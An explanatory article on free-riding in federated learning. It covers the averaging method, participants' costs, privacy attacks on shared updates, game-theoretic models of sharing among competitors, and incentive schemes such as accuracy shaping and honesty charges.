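# Free-riding in collaborative learning: why participants take the shared model without contributing, and how to deter them

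## What is collaborative learning, and what counts as free-riding?

Collaborative learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Its best-known form is federated learning, which the Google researchers McMahan, Moore and colleagues named in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). In their scheme, designed for phones, each phone improves a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which combines them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier among the products that use federated learning, and describes projects and proposals in reinsurance, drug discovery and medical imaging.

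Each party that joins, such as a phone or a hospital, is a participant. It sends back an update, and the updates are combined into the shared model. Every participant normally receives the shared model, whatever it sent, so a participant can take the model without contributing anything useful. Economists call this free-riding.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues also supplied the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg). Training goes in rounds. The server picks some or all of the participants and sends them the current weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Each participant trains on its own data and returns the changed weights. The server averages them, and the average is the starting point of the next round. Participants with more data count for more:

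$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the weight that participant $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is the number of records it declares, and $n$ is the total over all participants in the round.

Suppose three clinics train a model with a single weight, which starts at 1. The weight that best fits the records is 3 for clinic A, 4 for clinic B and 9 for clinic C. Local training moves the weight halfway from its starting point to the clinic's own best value.

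| Clinic | Records declared | Share of total | Weight sent back | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 100 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 100 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| All | 500 | 1.0 | | **2.7** |

The new shared weight is 2.7, and all three clinics receive it without having shown anyone their records. The next round gives 3.55, and later rounds approach 4.4, the average of the three clinics' best values, weighted by how many records each has.

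Averaging models works much better when participants start each round from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images and then averaged them. The average performed badly when the two models had started from different random weights, but much better than either model alone when they had started from the same weights. The server therefore has to send out the current model every round, so even a participant that does no work always has a nearly up-to-date copy.

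The other weak point is $n_k$. The server never sees the data, so it has to rely on the number of records each participant reports. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) presents an attack that exploits this. If clinic C declares 600 records instead of 100, its share rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the first round gives 3.85 instead of 2.7, and training moves toward 6.7 instead of 4.4.

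### Phones, organisations and unlike data

Federated learning has two main settings. In cross-device training, the participants are phones or other devices, up to ten billion of them by Avent and colleagues' count. A typical round uses 50 to 5,000 devices, and each device will probably take part only once. In cross-silo training, the participants are organisations, typically 2 to 100, which the server can identify and which can take part in every round.

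The settings also differ in who ends up with the model. According to *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2024), the server's operator owns the model in cross-device training, while the participants own it in cross-silo training. A phone's owner gets the better keyboard through an ordinary software release and has little reason to think about how it was trained. A bank that trains a fraud detector with its rivals has good reason to think about the training, because the rivals get the same detector. Free-riding is therefore mostly discussed as a cross-silo problem, although *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) notes that the most prominent production systems are cross-device.

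Participants' data are independent and identically distributed (iid) when their records come from the same distribution, as if someone had shuffled one big dataset and dealt it out. Otherwise the data are non-iid. Real data are usually non-iid in several ways at once. For example, people write the same word with different strokes, photographs of kangaroos come from both Australia and zoos, and two people may label the same sentence differently. The three clinics above have non-iid data, since each would choose a different weight. Such differences make free-riders harder to detect because an honest update can look odd, as Clinic C's 5.0 does beside 2.0 and 2.5.

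### Keeping updates private

Updates can leak private data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model with one input per word, where the non-zero entries in a phone's update show exactly which words its owner typed. Two techniques address this, but both make contributions harder to check.

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much an output can reveal about any one record. In its basic form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any given result by no more than a fixed factor. Designers achieve this by adding random noise, either to the combined model or to each update before it leaves the participant. Adding noise to each update reduces accuracy more and also makes honest updates harder to tell from invented ones.

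Secure aggregation is cryptography that lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. In the usual design, pairs of participants agree on random numbers, which one adds and the other subtracts. Clinics A, B and C owe the server 1.2, 0.5 and 1.0. If A and B agree on 7, and B and C agree on 4, then A sends 8.2, B sends −2.5 and C sends −3.0. Each number on its own is meaningless, but the three still add up to 2.7. (Real protocols wrap the arithmetic around a fixed range, so that the masked numbers look entirely random.)

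### Degrees of free-riding

A free-rider is a participant that receives the shared model while contributing nothing, or clearly less than it would if it trained alone.

In the simplest case, which is the one most authors have in mind, a free-rider contributes nothing. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) separates "anonymous" free-riders, who have no data or computing power to offer, from "selfish" ones, who have both but withhold them.

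Contributing too little needs a yardstick, and Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, provide one. Their participant pays a cost $c$ for each record it collects and gains a model of accuracy $a(m)$ from $m$ records. Working alone, it picks the $m$ that makes $a(m) - cm$ as large as possible, so it stops collecting at the point where one more record would add just as much accuracy as it costs. Their simplified accuracy curve is

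$$a(m) = a_{\text{opt}} - 2\sqrt{k/m}$$

where $a_{\text{opt}}$ is the best accuracy anyone could reach and $k$ measures how hard the task is. Setting the slope of this curve equal to $c$ gives the amount the participant collects alone:

$$m^* = k^{1/3}\,c^{-2/3}$$

Suppose $a_{\text{opt}}$ is 0.95, $k$ is 8 and each record costs a millionth of what perfect accuracy is worth. Working alone, the participant collects 20,000 records and reaches an accuracy of 0.91, or 0.89 after the 0.02 cost of the records. If it joins a group and sends the results of training on only 5,000 records, it is free-riding, even though every record is real and it has followed the protocol exactly.

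This yardstick judges each participant by its own circumstances, so a clinic with 200 patients that trains on all 200 is not free-riding, however little that adds to a pool of 80,000. The server can rarely apply the yardstick because it depends on the participant's cost, $c$. *Paid with Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that only the participant normally knows its own costs, and that auditing them is expensive.

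A participant that finds data too expensive to collect would collect none if it worked alone, so it cannot contribute less than it would alone. If it contributes nothing to the collaboration, it counts as a free-rider only because the definition includes contributing nothing. That label seems harsh, since one of the main arguments for collaborating is that it brings in parties who could never afford to train a model themselves.

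A participant that returns no update is easy to spot, so a free-rider who wants to keep receiving the model will send a fake one. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) uses the term plain free-riding for sending back the received model unchanged. If clinic C did this in the first round above, it would return 1.0, and everyone, including clinic C, would receive a shared weight of 1.9 instead of 2.7. Disguised free-riding means sending a made-up update that resembles the result of real training, such as the received weights plus random noise. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) was the first paper to study made-up updates as an attack, by a participant that has no data and wants the model or the rewards that go with it.

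### What free-riding is not

Poisoning is sending corrupted updates, or training on corrupted data, to damage the shared model or plant a hidden fault in it. A free-rider wants to use the shared model, so it needs the model to work. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues therefore class poisoning as malicious and free-riding as exploitative.

A saboteur who wants to shift the average has a motive to declare a huge dataset, while a free-rider who wants the model undisturbed has a motive to declare a small one, unless rewards depend on declared size. Because Fraboni and colleagues' free-riders try not to disturb training, defences that detect outlying updates are poorly suited to catching them. The distinction rests on intention, though, because noise from a lazy participant can lower accuracy just as noise from a saboteur can.

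Participants can miss rounds unintentionally because of slow or dropped connections. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the devices in a cross-device round to fail or drop out because of low battery or lost wi-fi. The server cannot determine why an update is missing, so a participant can also stall on purpose and blame the network. One missing update is therefore very weak evidence of free-riding. The evidence is stronger when a named organisation misses most rounds and still collects the model at the end.

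### A good that the server can withhold

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a grain of rice. It is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives streetlight as an example of a non-excludable good, because whoever pays for the lamp cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it. Public goods, such as national defence, are neither rival nor excludable. Club goods, such as a film in a cinema, are non-rival but excludable.

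Public goods invite free-riding. In the encyclopedia's example, a radio station costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two people, Bob and Sally. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If only Bob pays, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and there is no station. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than if they had cooperated, as this one does.

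A trained model is non-rival. The server can copy it for almost nothing, and one bank's use of a fraud detector doesn't stop others from using it, though it may reduce their competitive edge. Authors seem to disagree about whether a model is excludable. *Social Welfare Maximization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) treats it as a true public good because every organisation receives it regardless of contribution. Wang and colleagues also call models non-exclusive, but they design contracts that give better models to those who contribute more.

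The disagreement is mostly about whether to treat the sharing rule as fixed. Under ordinary federated averaging everyone gets the model, but the server could follow a different rule. Excludability can often be changed in this way. Radio was a public good until encryption made it possible to shut out listeners who had not paid, and *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, from the textbook publisher CORE Econ, describes excludability as something that new technology can change.

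Instead of only granting or refusing access to the full model, the server can train a second copy on part of the contributions, or add noise to the weights, to provide any accuracy up to that of the full model. Karimireddy and colleagues use the term accuracy shaping for setting the quality of the model a participant receives by how much that participant contributed. On the curve used above, 80,000 pooled records give an accuracy of 0.93 and 5,000 give 0.87, so a participant that sent 5,000 could receive a model with any accuracy in between. It should not receive less than 0.87, which it could get by training on its own records without joining. A scheme is individually rational if it leaves no participant worse off than training alone, and a scheme that is not individually rational drives participants away. The server also needs a way to measure contribution, commonly the Shapley value, which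 is a participant's average added value over all the orders in which the group could be assembled.

Most remedies for free-riding depend on this power to refuse or degrade the model. Because the model can be copied for free, giving someone a weakened copy wastes value they could have had. Karimireddy and colleagues concede that once the data exist, open access is best for everyone in the short run. The case for exclusion is that without it there may be much less data to share.

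The server can also easily lose this power, because federated averaging sends out the full weights every round and participants can keep them. Degrading the final copy achieves little if a free-rider has saved the one from the round before, so the server has to limit the quality of the copies it sends during training too. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) measures how well exclusion works by dividing the computing effort a participant needs to get an equivalent model for itself by the effort of training the model from scratch. The ratio is close to zero if a participant can save the weights. The paper's design never gives any participant more than a slice of the network, and it keeps scrambling the slices so that pieces collected at different times do not fit together. In the paper's tests, repairing a mismatched set took at least 60% of the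 training text needed to train from scratch.

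## Why would a participant hold back data or updates?

A participant may hold back because contributing costs money, because its updates could expose its records, or because a better shared model would also help its competitors. A participant that wants to save money trains on few records or none, while one that worries about privacy may train on all its records and then add noise to its updates. A participant that competes with the others may even prefer them to end up with a worse model than its own.

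### Cost

For an organisation, training takes fairly little computing power and bandwidth. In *FedIHRAS*, a radiology system with four participants, each participant sent 94.3 MB per round for 47 rounds, or 4.4 GB in total, which ordinary broadband can carry. Training took 18.3 hours, about twice as long as on pooled data. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* describes a network of German hospitals in which one pass over 12 training cases took 69.6 seconds, compared with 90.4 seconds for pooled training. *FedGUI* (2026), which covers models that operate phone and computer interfaces, used a single high-end consumer graphics card for training. Its models with two billion parameters were small enough for phones with 16 GB of memory.

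On a phone, the battery matters more. *Pinching Antennas-Assisted Low-Latency Federated Learning Over Multi-User Wireless Networks* (2026) uses a common formula for the energy a device spends in one round:

$$E = P\,\tau + \xi\, C\, D\, f^2$$

The first term is the energy used for uploading, which is the transmitter's power $P$ times the upload time $\tau$. The second is the energy used for computing, where $D$ is the number of records, $C$ the processor cycles each record needs, $f$ the processor's speed and $\xi$ a constant that depends on the chip. Suppose a round takes 8 joules of computing and 2 joules of uploading. A phone that trains on a tenth of its records uses 2.8 joules instead of 10. The upload still takes 2 joules because an update is the same size regardless of how many records the phone trains on. A phone that sends a made-up update therefore saves the computing energy but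 still uses the upload energy.

Usable data takes much more work, because people have to prepare it. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* reports that clinicians needed a median of 9.4 minutes per patient to extract a study's variables from health records by hand, and 3.6 minutes with help from a language model. At those rates, 1,000 patients would take 157 hours by hand and 60 hours with help. The records also have to match those of the other participants. *Assessing and improving research readiness in PCORnet®*, which describes a network for research on health records held at many institutions, reports that new partners generally need a couple of rounds of data curation to resolve major problems.

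Participants spend staff time on more than data. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, a commentary on medical projects, attributes most of the budget to coordination, governance and explaining results to the people who will use them. It adds that every model update needs a security review and that published studies systematically under-report such costs.

A free-rider can avoid only some of these costs. An organisation has to negotiate agreements and install software before it receives any model, so those costs are more likely to keep it out than to make it a free-rider. But it can skip preparing more records. A hospital might join with the 2,000 records it already has in good order and leave another 10,000 unprepared. The cost of preparing each record is the $c$ in Karimireddy and colleagues' yardstick, and a participant has less reason to bear it when other participants' records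 can serve the same purpose.

### What updates give away

The privacy motive is stronger if updates expose training data, and evidence that they do has grown. *Stealing Exact Training Data From Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) showed that one ordinary participant could reconstruct sentences from other participants' training text. The participant recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences exactly, with 100% precision, meaning that every sentence it reported was in the training text. Most earlier attacks assumed a server that sees each participant's update separately, but this participant saw only successive versions of the shared model, which combine everyone's contributions.

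The attack works under particular conditions:

- **Full fine-tuning.** The participants update every weight of an existing language model. Sending only a small set of added weights, which was the option with the lowest communication cost in *FedGUI*, falls outside the test.
- **Model type.** The full attack needs a "parallel-residual" model, in which the two main parts of each layer work side by side instead of one after the other. The tests used Pythia and GPT-J models, which have this design. On GPT-2, which does not, a reduced version of the attack reported 57 sentences, of which 38 were right.
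- **Amount of text.** The 80.2% figure comes from rounds whose text held up to four times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the model's hidden dimension, the number of values it uses to represent each token. That dimension was 768 in the smallest model.

Within those limits, how much the attack recovered depended heavily on how much text went into the average. When four other participants each trained on 32 sentences of up to 16 tokens, it recovered 100 of the 128 sentences. It recovered 41% to 43% of 512 shorter sentences, and almost nothing when there was far more text. With passages of up to 96 tokens, recovery also dropped sharply, and a third of the reported sentences were wrong. A round with thousands of phones is therefore a poor target, but a few organisations fine-tuning a model on short notes are much closer to the test conditions.

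A free-rider receives the same models as everyone else, so it can attempt this attack as easily as an honest participant can. Secure aggregation would probably not help either, since it hides the individual updates but still delivers their sum, which is all the attack uses.

Adding random noise to the updates reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level Shrikanth and colleagues tried. Clipping, which caps the size of an update, made no difference. Recovery also failed when the server used FedAdam, which rescales each step before applying it, but Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

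The same caution applies to noise. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, studied a server that sees each participant's update separately. With noise of standard deviation 0.001 on every value of the update, an older attack recovered nothing, but their new one recovered about 71% of the words when the update came from a single short text and 19% when it came from eight. Participants could have added about ten times as much noise, because the fine-tuned model's accuracy on a quiz hardly fell until the noise exceeded 0.01. Kalikman and colleagues did not test their attack at that noise level or with secure aggregation.

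All of these protections have a price. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, point out that cryptographic methods that keep updates encrypted give strong protection but add a lot of communication and computing. Noise is cheaper to add but leaves a lasting gap in the quality of the model. For training with clipped updates and added noise, they prove that the final loss (the error that training tries to reduce) exceeds the loss without noise by at most

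$$\frac{\eta\, L\, a^2 \sigma^2}{2\mu}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a$ is the clipping limit, $\sigma$ is the noise scale, and $L$ and $\mu$ describe how sharply the loss curves. The bound does not shrink with more rounds of training, and doubling the noise quadruples it. A smaller learning rate reduces the gap but slows training. The proof covers only simple, bowl-shaped losses, which neural networks don't have, but the general result agrees with what people see in practice.

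### Noise as partial free-riding

A participant in a group may add noise to its updates because others can see them, which it has no reason to do when it trains alone. The noisy updates contain less information than its training produced. Whether this is free-riding depends on how much noise it adds compared with the others.

Suppose ten participants send an update for one weight, and each adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The server averages the ten updates with equal shares, and the noise partly cancels out. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of

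$$\frac{1}{10}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_{10}^2} = \frac{\sqrt{10}}{10} = 0.316$$

If one participant increases its noise to 3, the noise in the average rises by 34%, to $\sqrt{9 + 9}/10 = 0.424$, and all ten participants receive the noisier model.

In return, the participant gets much better privacy. The fixed factor in the definition of differential privacy is $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means less can leak. In the standard way of adding noise, $\varepsilon$ is inversely proportional to the noise scale, so tripling the noise cuts $\varepsilon$ to a third. If $\varepsilon$ was 3, it falls to 1, and the factor falls from about 20 to about 2.7.

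The participant keeps all of this benefit and bears only its share of the harm, so others have the same reason to raise their noise:

| Participants that raise their noise from 1 to 3 | Noise in the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.424 |
| 5 | 0.707 |
| 9 | 0.906 |
| 10 | 0.949 |

Raising the noise in one's updates becomes more tempting as more participants do it. The first of ten participants to raise its noise from 1 to 3 makes the average 34% noisier, but the tenth makes it only 5% noisier because the average is already so noisy. Once all ten have done so, everyone's model has three times the original noise. Each update is also worth much less to the group, since it takes nine updates with noise of 3 to match one with noise of 1.

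This calculation assumes that the server sees each update. If secure aggregation hides the individual updates, only the total noise matters for privacy, so a participant may instead be tempted to add none and let the other nine protect it. Hong and Duan have proposed putting a price on noise, but under any such scheme, whatever hides a participant's records also makes its contribution harder to check.

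### A game between two participants who value privacy

Pejó, Tang and Biczók (2017), in *Together or Alone*, treat the choice of protection as a game between two players, each with its own dataset. Each player chooses a level of protection $p$ between 0, which means no protection, and 1, which means revealing nothing. Player $n$'s payoff is

$$u_n(p_1, p_2) = B_n \cdot b\big(\theta_n, \Phi_n(p_1, p_2)\big) - C_n \cdot c(p_n)$$

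Here $\theta_n$ is the player's prediction error when it trains alone, and $\Phi_n$ is its error when the two train together, which rises with either player's protection. The function $b$ gives the benefit of the improvement and is zero if training together is no better. The function $c$ gives the privacy loss, which falls from 1 with no protection to 0 with full protection. The weights $B_n$ and $C_n$ represent how much the player cares about accuracy and privacy. The game leaves out computing costs and any advantage a player gains when a competitor has a bad model.

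To measure the harm that protection does, they define the price of privacy:

$$PoP = 1 - \frac{\sum_n b\big(\theta_n, \Phi_n(p_1^*, p_2^*)\big)}{\sum_n b\big(\theta_n, \Phi_n(0, 0)\big)}$$

The players choose the levels $p_1^*$ and $p_2^*$ in an equilibrium. The fraction compares the total benefit they get at these levels with the total they would get without any protection. A price of 0 means they lose none of the benefit of working together, and a price of 1 means they lose all of it.

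There is always an equilibrium in which both players choose full protection and don't collaborate. If one player reveals nothing, the other would lose privacy by sharing without improving its model, so its best response is also to reveal nothing. In this equilibrium, the price of privacy is 1. A player that gives privacy no weight always shares without protection, and if neither player gives privacy any weight, the price of privacy is 0.

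A simple case shows how both outcomes can exist at once. Let the benefit to each player be $10(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, the privacy loss be $1-p_n$, and the weights be $B = 1$ and $C = 4$. Player 1's payoff is then

$$(1 - p_1)\,\big[10(1 - p_2) - 4\big]$$

If player 2 shares everything, the bracket equals 6, so player 1 also does best by sharing everything. If player 2 reveals nothing, the bracket equals −4, and player 1 does best by revealing nothing. Player 1's best choice switches when player 2's protection reaches 0.6. Each player wants to share as long as it expects the other to share enough, so the main obstacle is mistrust. In the previous section's radio station example, by contrast, Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does.

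Pejó and colleagues tested the game on film recommendations. They used about a million ratings from the MovieLens website and ten million from Netflix, and divided the users between two players. The players took turns training one model that predicts ratings. Training together gave lower errors than training alone, however unequally the researchers divided the users, and the player with fewer ratings gained more. A player could protect its data by deleting some of its ratings or by adding random noise to all of them, for differential privacy.

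Deleting ratings led to all-or-nothing choices. With the MovieLens ratings split equally and one player unconcerned about privacy, the other would share everything if its privacy weight was at most 0.99 times its accuracy weight, and otherwise nothing. Adding noise allowed a compromise over a middle range of weights:

| Weight on privacy divided by weight on accuracy | What the players do | Price of privacy |
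|---|---|---|
| Both 0 to 0.3 | Neither adds noise | 0 |
| One 0 to 0.3, the other 0.4 to 0.9 | The more concerned player adds noise ($\varepsilon = 4$) | 0.066 |
| Both 0.4 to 0.9 | Both add noise ($\varepsilon = 4$) | 0.131 |
| Either 1 or more | No collaboration | 1 |

The players lose about 13% of the possible benefit when both are moderately concerned about privacy, and all of it once either is slightly more concerned. The compromise also protects privacy only weakly, because an $\varepsilon$ of 4 allows one rating to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 55. The exact level depends partly on the method, since Pejó and colleagues measured accuracy at a few levels of noise and drew straight lines between them.

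In practice the players could not draw these curves, because measuring $\Phi_n$ requires both datasets, which the players want to avoid pooling. Pejó and colleagues suggest that each player split its data in two and use the halves to imitate the collaboration. In a test on Netflix data, this led both players to conclude that they should share without protection. The real equilibrium was for both to add some noise, at a price of 0.25. The mistake left both better off, with payoffs of 0.21 and 0.07 instead of 0.14 and 0.06.

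The experiment also showed that a player's protection hurt its own accuracy more than the other player's, which discourages excessive protection. This depends on the players adding noise to their ratings before training, so that it stays in the one model they both use. A participant that instead adds noise to a finished update can keep a clean copy for itself, and a competitor has good reason to do so.

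### When sharing with a competitor pays

Competitors often have the most useful data for each other, because they serve similar customers. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, ask when two of them should pool it. Their example is a city's taxi firms, which use trip data to schedule drivers. A firm with data on $n$ trips has a cost per kilometre of

$$c(n) = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

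where $a$ is the cost with a perfect model, $b$ is the amount that better models could save, and $\beta$ is larger for easier learning tasks. The similarity of the firms' services is $\gamma$, which is 0 if customers see no connection between them and close to 1 if they see no difference.

If the firms pool their data, both end up with the same cost. The firm with less data always gains, because it cuts its costs and catches up with its rival. The firm with more data also cuts its costs but loses its lead. If the firms compete by deciding how much to supply, a firm with data on $n$ trips gains from pooling with a rival that has $r$ trips when

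$$(2 - \gamma)\left(n^{-\beta} - (n + r)^{-\beta}\right) > \gamma\left(r^{-\beta} - n^{-\beta}\right)$$

The left side reflects the saving from having more data, and the right side reflects the lead that the firm gives up. When $\beta$ is 1, this simplifies to

$$\left(\frac{r}{n}\right)^2 > \frac{\gamma}{2}$$

If the firms compete on price instead, the right side becomes $\gamma/(2 - \gamma^2)$, which is a harder test to pass. The larger firm should therefore share only if its rival has at least this much data, as a share of its own:

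| Similarity of services ($\gamma$) | Competing on quantity | Competing on price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 77% |
| 0.95 | 69% | 93% |

A firm with data on 100,000 trips should refuse to share it with a rival that has 50,000 if their services are very similar ($\gamma = 0.8$). It should agree if the services are fairly different ($\gamma = 0.4$), where the threshold for sharing is that the rival has 45% as much data as the firm. Harder learning tasks make sharing more attractive, because extra data keeps improving the model for longer. For very similar services that compete on quantity, the threshold falls from 63% to 58% when the task is harder ($\beta = 0.5$ instead of 1).

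Tsoy and Konstantinov also consider partial pooling, where the two firms bargain over what fraction of its data each shares. The smaller firm then always shares all its data, and the larger firm shares part of its own. In the case above, with $\gamma$ at 0.8 and $\beta$ at 1, by their formula the larger firm hands over about 16,000 of its 100,000 trips in return for all 50,000 of its rival's, so it holds back most of its data with the rival's agreement. If the smaller firm has very little data, it gets almost nothing in return. Simulations of markets with more firms gave similar results, with smaller groups forming when services were more alike or the learning task was easier.

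Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, study firms that compete directly on the quality of their models, as hotel search engines do. A firm's profit in their model is its share of customers times its precision, the chance that a customer accepts what the firm recommends. Customers are more likely to visit firms with more precise models. Suppose firm A has a precision of 0.40 and firm B 0.30, customers divide in proportion, and a model trained on all the data would reach 0.44:

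| | A's share of customers | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 57% | 0.229 | 0.129 |
| Full sharing | 50% | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| Equal gains | 57% | 0.251 | 0.141 |

Full sharing leaves A worse off than no sharing, so A would refuse. In the last row, A receives all the data and B receives only enough to reach a precision of 0.33. Both firms' precision and profits rise by 10%, and customers divide as before. Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that an equal-gains contract like this always exists, and that no other contract could make one firm better off without hurting another. The contract is, in effect, a form of accuracy shaping.

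In a test on Expedia hotel bookings, with 20,000 records divided among two to ten imaginary firms, the contract raised profits by 8% to 68%. The gains were largest when predictions were hard and the firms had similar amounts of data. A firm could try to profit by declaring fewer records than it had, which would leave its rivals with less data. A single firm doing this gained at most 0.04%, and two firms doing it at once gained at most 1.4%.

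These results are more encouraging than those for the all-or-nothing case, but the contract needs a trusted party to collect every firm's raw records and give each firm the right number of them. Federated learning is designed to avoid collecting raw records in one place. Both papers also assume that the firms' data come from the same distribution, and neither studies real firms deciding whether to share.

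### Competitors that spoil the shared model

A competitor that has agreed to take part can still send misleading updates. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study this with a simple task. Each of $N$ participants has some records and wants to estimate the average of the whole population, $\mu$. Each sends the average of its own records, and the server sends back the average of those averages. Participant $i$'s reward is

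$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \lVert\theta_j - \mu\rVert^2 - \lambda_i \lVert\theta_i - \mu\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is its own final estimate. The first term is the average error of the other participants, so their mistakes are good for $i$. The second term is its own error, and $\lambda_i$ says how much it cares about that compared with the others' errors.

Participants can add noise to what they send. A moderate amount has the same effect as hiding some of their records, because an average of fewer records is less precise. Unlike in the recommendation experiment, a participant knows its own noise and can remove it from the result. In the earlier example, the participant that raised its noise to 3 can subtract that noise from the average it receives, which leaves noise of 0.3 from the other nine. Each of the others is left with 0.412 even after subtracting its own noise. The participant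 therefore makes its rivals' estimates worse without harming its own.

Dorner and colleagues prove that in their model, a participant always gains by adding more noise to its contribution, as long as any of the others still use the shared result. No equilibrium exists with a limited amount of distortion, so the shared result becomes worthless and everyone might as well work alone.

Their remedy is a charge for sending something far from the average of all the messages, with the money shared out among the other participants. The charge for participant $i$ is $C$ times the squared distance between its message and the average. Honesty is an equilibrium if

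$$C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2 - 1}$$

and joining pays for a participant, given at least three participants and honesty from the others, if

$$\lambda_i > \frac{N}{(N-1)^2}$$

With ten participants, $C$ must exceed 0.0125 and $\lambda_i$ must exceed 0.12, so joining is worthwhile even for a participant that cares eight times as much about its rivals' errors as about its own. With three participants, $\lambda_i$ must exceed 0.75. Cooperation is easier in large groups because each participant's estimates improve greatly with the others' records, while its own records barely help any rival.

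Dorner and colleagues also simulated training neural networks to recognize handwritten characters and classify the sentiment of tweets. Without a charge, participants that wanted the others to do badly gained by adding noise to their updates. With a large enough charge, they did best by adding almost none. In the handwriting test, 90% of participants paid very little when everyone was honest, even though differences in people's handwriting make honest updates differ.

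Where participants cannot pay each other, the server can send a noisier result to anyone whose message looks suspicious. Dorner and colleagues' first published version of this scheme contained a mistake. The scheme works only if every participant relies at least slightly on the shared result. Unlike a free-rider, a saboteur that ignores the result loses nothing when the server sends it a bad copy, so it can add as much noise as it likes to its messages.

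## Why does giving everyone the same model reduce what they contribute?

When everyone receives the same model, each participant already gets most of the accuracy it wants from the others' records. Collecting another record improves its model less than it would if the participant worked alone, but costs just as much, so the participant stops collecting sooner. Karimireddy and colleagues studied this in a game where participants care only about accuracy and the cost of data. They found that the group collects no more data in total than the member with the lowest collection cost would have collected alone.

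### One participant alone

On the accuracy curve from the first section, one more record adds $\sqrt{k}/m^{3/2}$ to the accuracy of a participant that has $m$. Working alone, the participant stops at $m^* = k^{1/3}c^{-2/3}$ records, where its accuracy is $2(kc)^{1/3}$ below the best possible and its records have cost $(kc)^{1/3}$. Its utility $u$, which is accuracy minus cost, is then

$$u(m^*) = a_{\text{opt}} - 3(kc)^{1/3}$$

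In a task easier than the one in the first section, with $k = 1$, $a_{\text{opt}} = 0.95$ and $c = 0.000001$, the participant collects 10,000 records at a cost of 0.01. It reaches an accuracy of 0.93 and a utility of 0.92. Collecting 20,000 records would raise its accuracy only to 0.936 and reduce its utility to 0.916.

### Ten participants and one shared model

Now ten such participants join, and the server trains one model on all their records and gives it to everyone. Participant $i$'s utility is $a(M) - cm_i$, where $m_i$ is the number of records it collects and $M$ is the total.

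If all ten participants keep collecting 10,000 records each, the pool holds 100,000, and one more record adds about 0.00000003 to accuracy, a thirty-second of the cost of collecting it. Every participant would therefore do better by collecting fewer. Each still wants to train on 10,000 records in total, as it did alone, so if the others supply 7,000 it adds 3,000, and if they supply 10,000 or more it adds none.

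In equilibrium the total is therefore 10,000 records. If all ten participants have the same cost, they can split this in any way, such as 1,000 each. If costs differ, the participant with the lowest cost supplies everything. Suppose one participant pays 0.000001 per record and the rest pay twice as much. Each of the others would collect 6,300 records alone, but in the group they add nothing because there are already 10,000. They get an accuracy of 0.93 without collecting any data, while the participant with the lowest cost has a utility of 0.92, the same as before it joined.

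The group as a whole should collect more, because each record improves the model for all ten participants. With $n$ participants, the best total is where $n\sqrt{k}/M^{3/2} = c$, which gives

$$M = n^{2/3}\,m^*$$

For ten participants, this is about 46,400 records.

| | Total records | Accuracy | Summed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 100,000 | 0.930 | 9.20 |
| Shared model, each chooses for itself | 10,000 | 0.930 | 9.29 |
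| Best for the group | 46,400 | 0.941 | 9.36 |

With sharing, 90,000 fewer records are collected, but accuracy does not improve. The gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.16, or 56%. For 100 participants the share is 42%, and it approaches a third as the group grows. Karimireddy and colleagues call the outcome "catastrophic free-riding", which describes the amount of data better than the participants' welfare. A group of 100 would collect less than a twentieth of the records that would be best for it, but it would still be better off than if everyone trained alone.

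In the example, the ten participants' summed utility is highest when each collects 4,640 records, less than half of what it would collect alone. All ten would still count as free-riders by the yardstick for free-riding, because it measures whether participants rely on others' data, not whether the group has too little.

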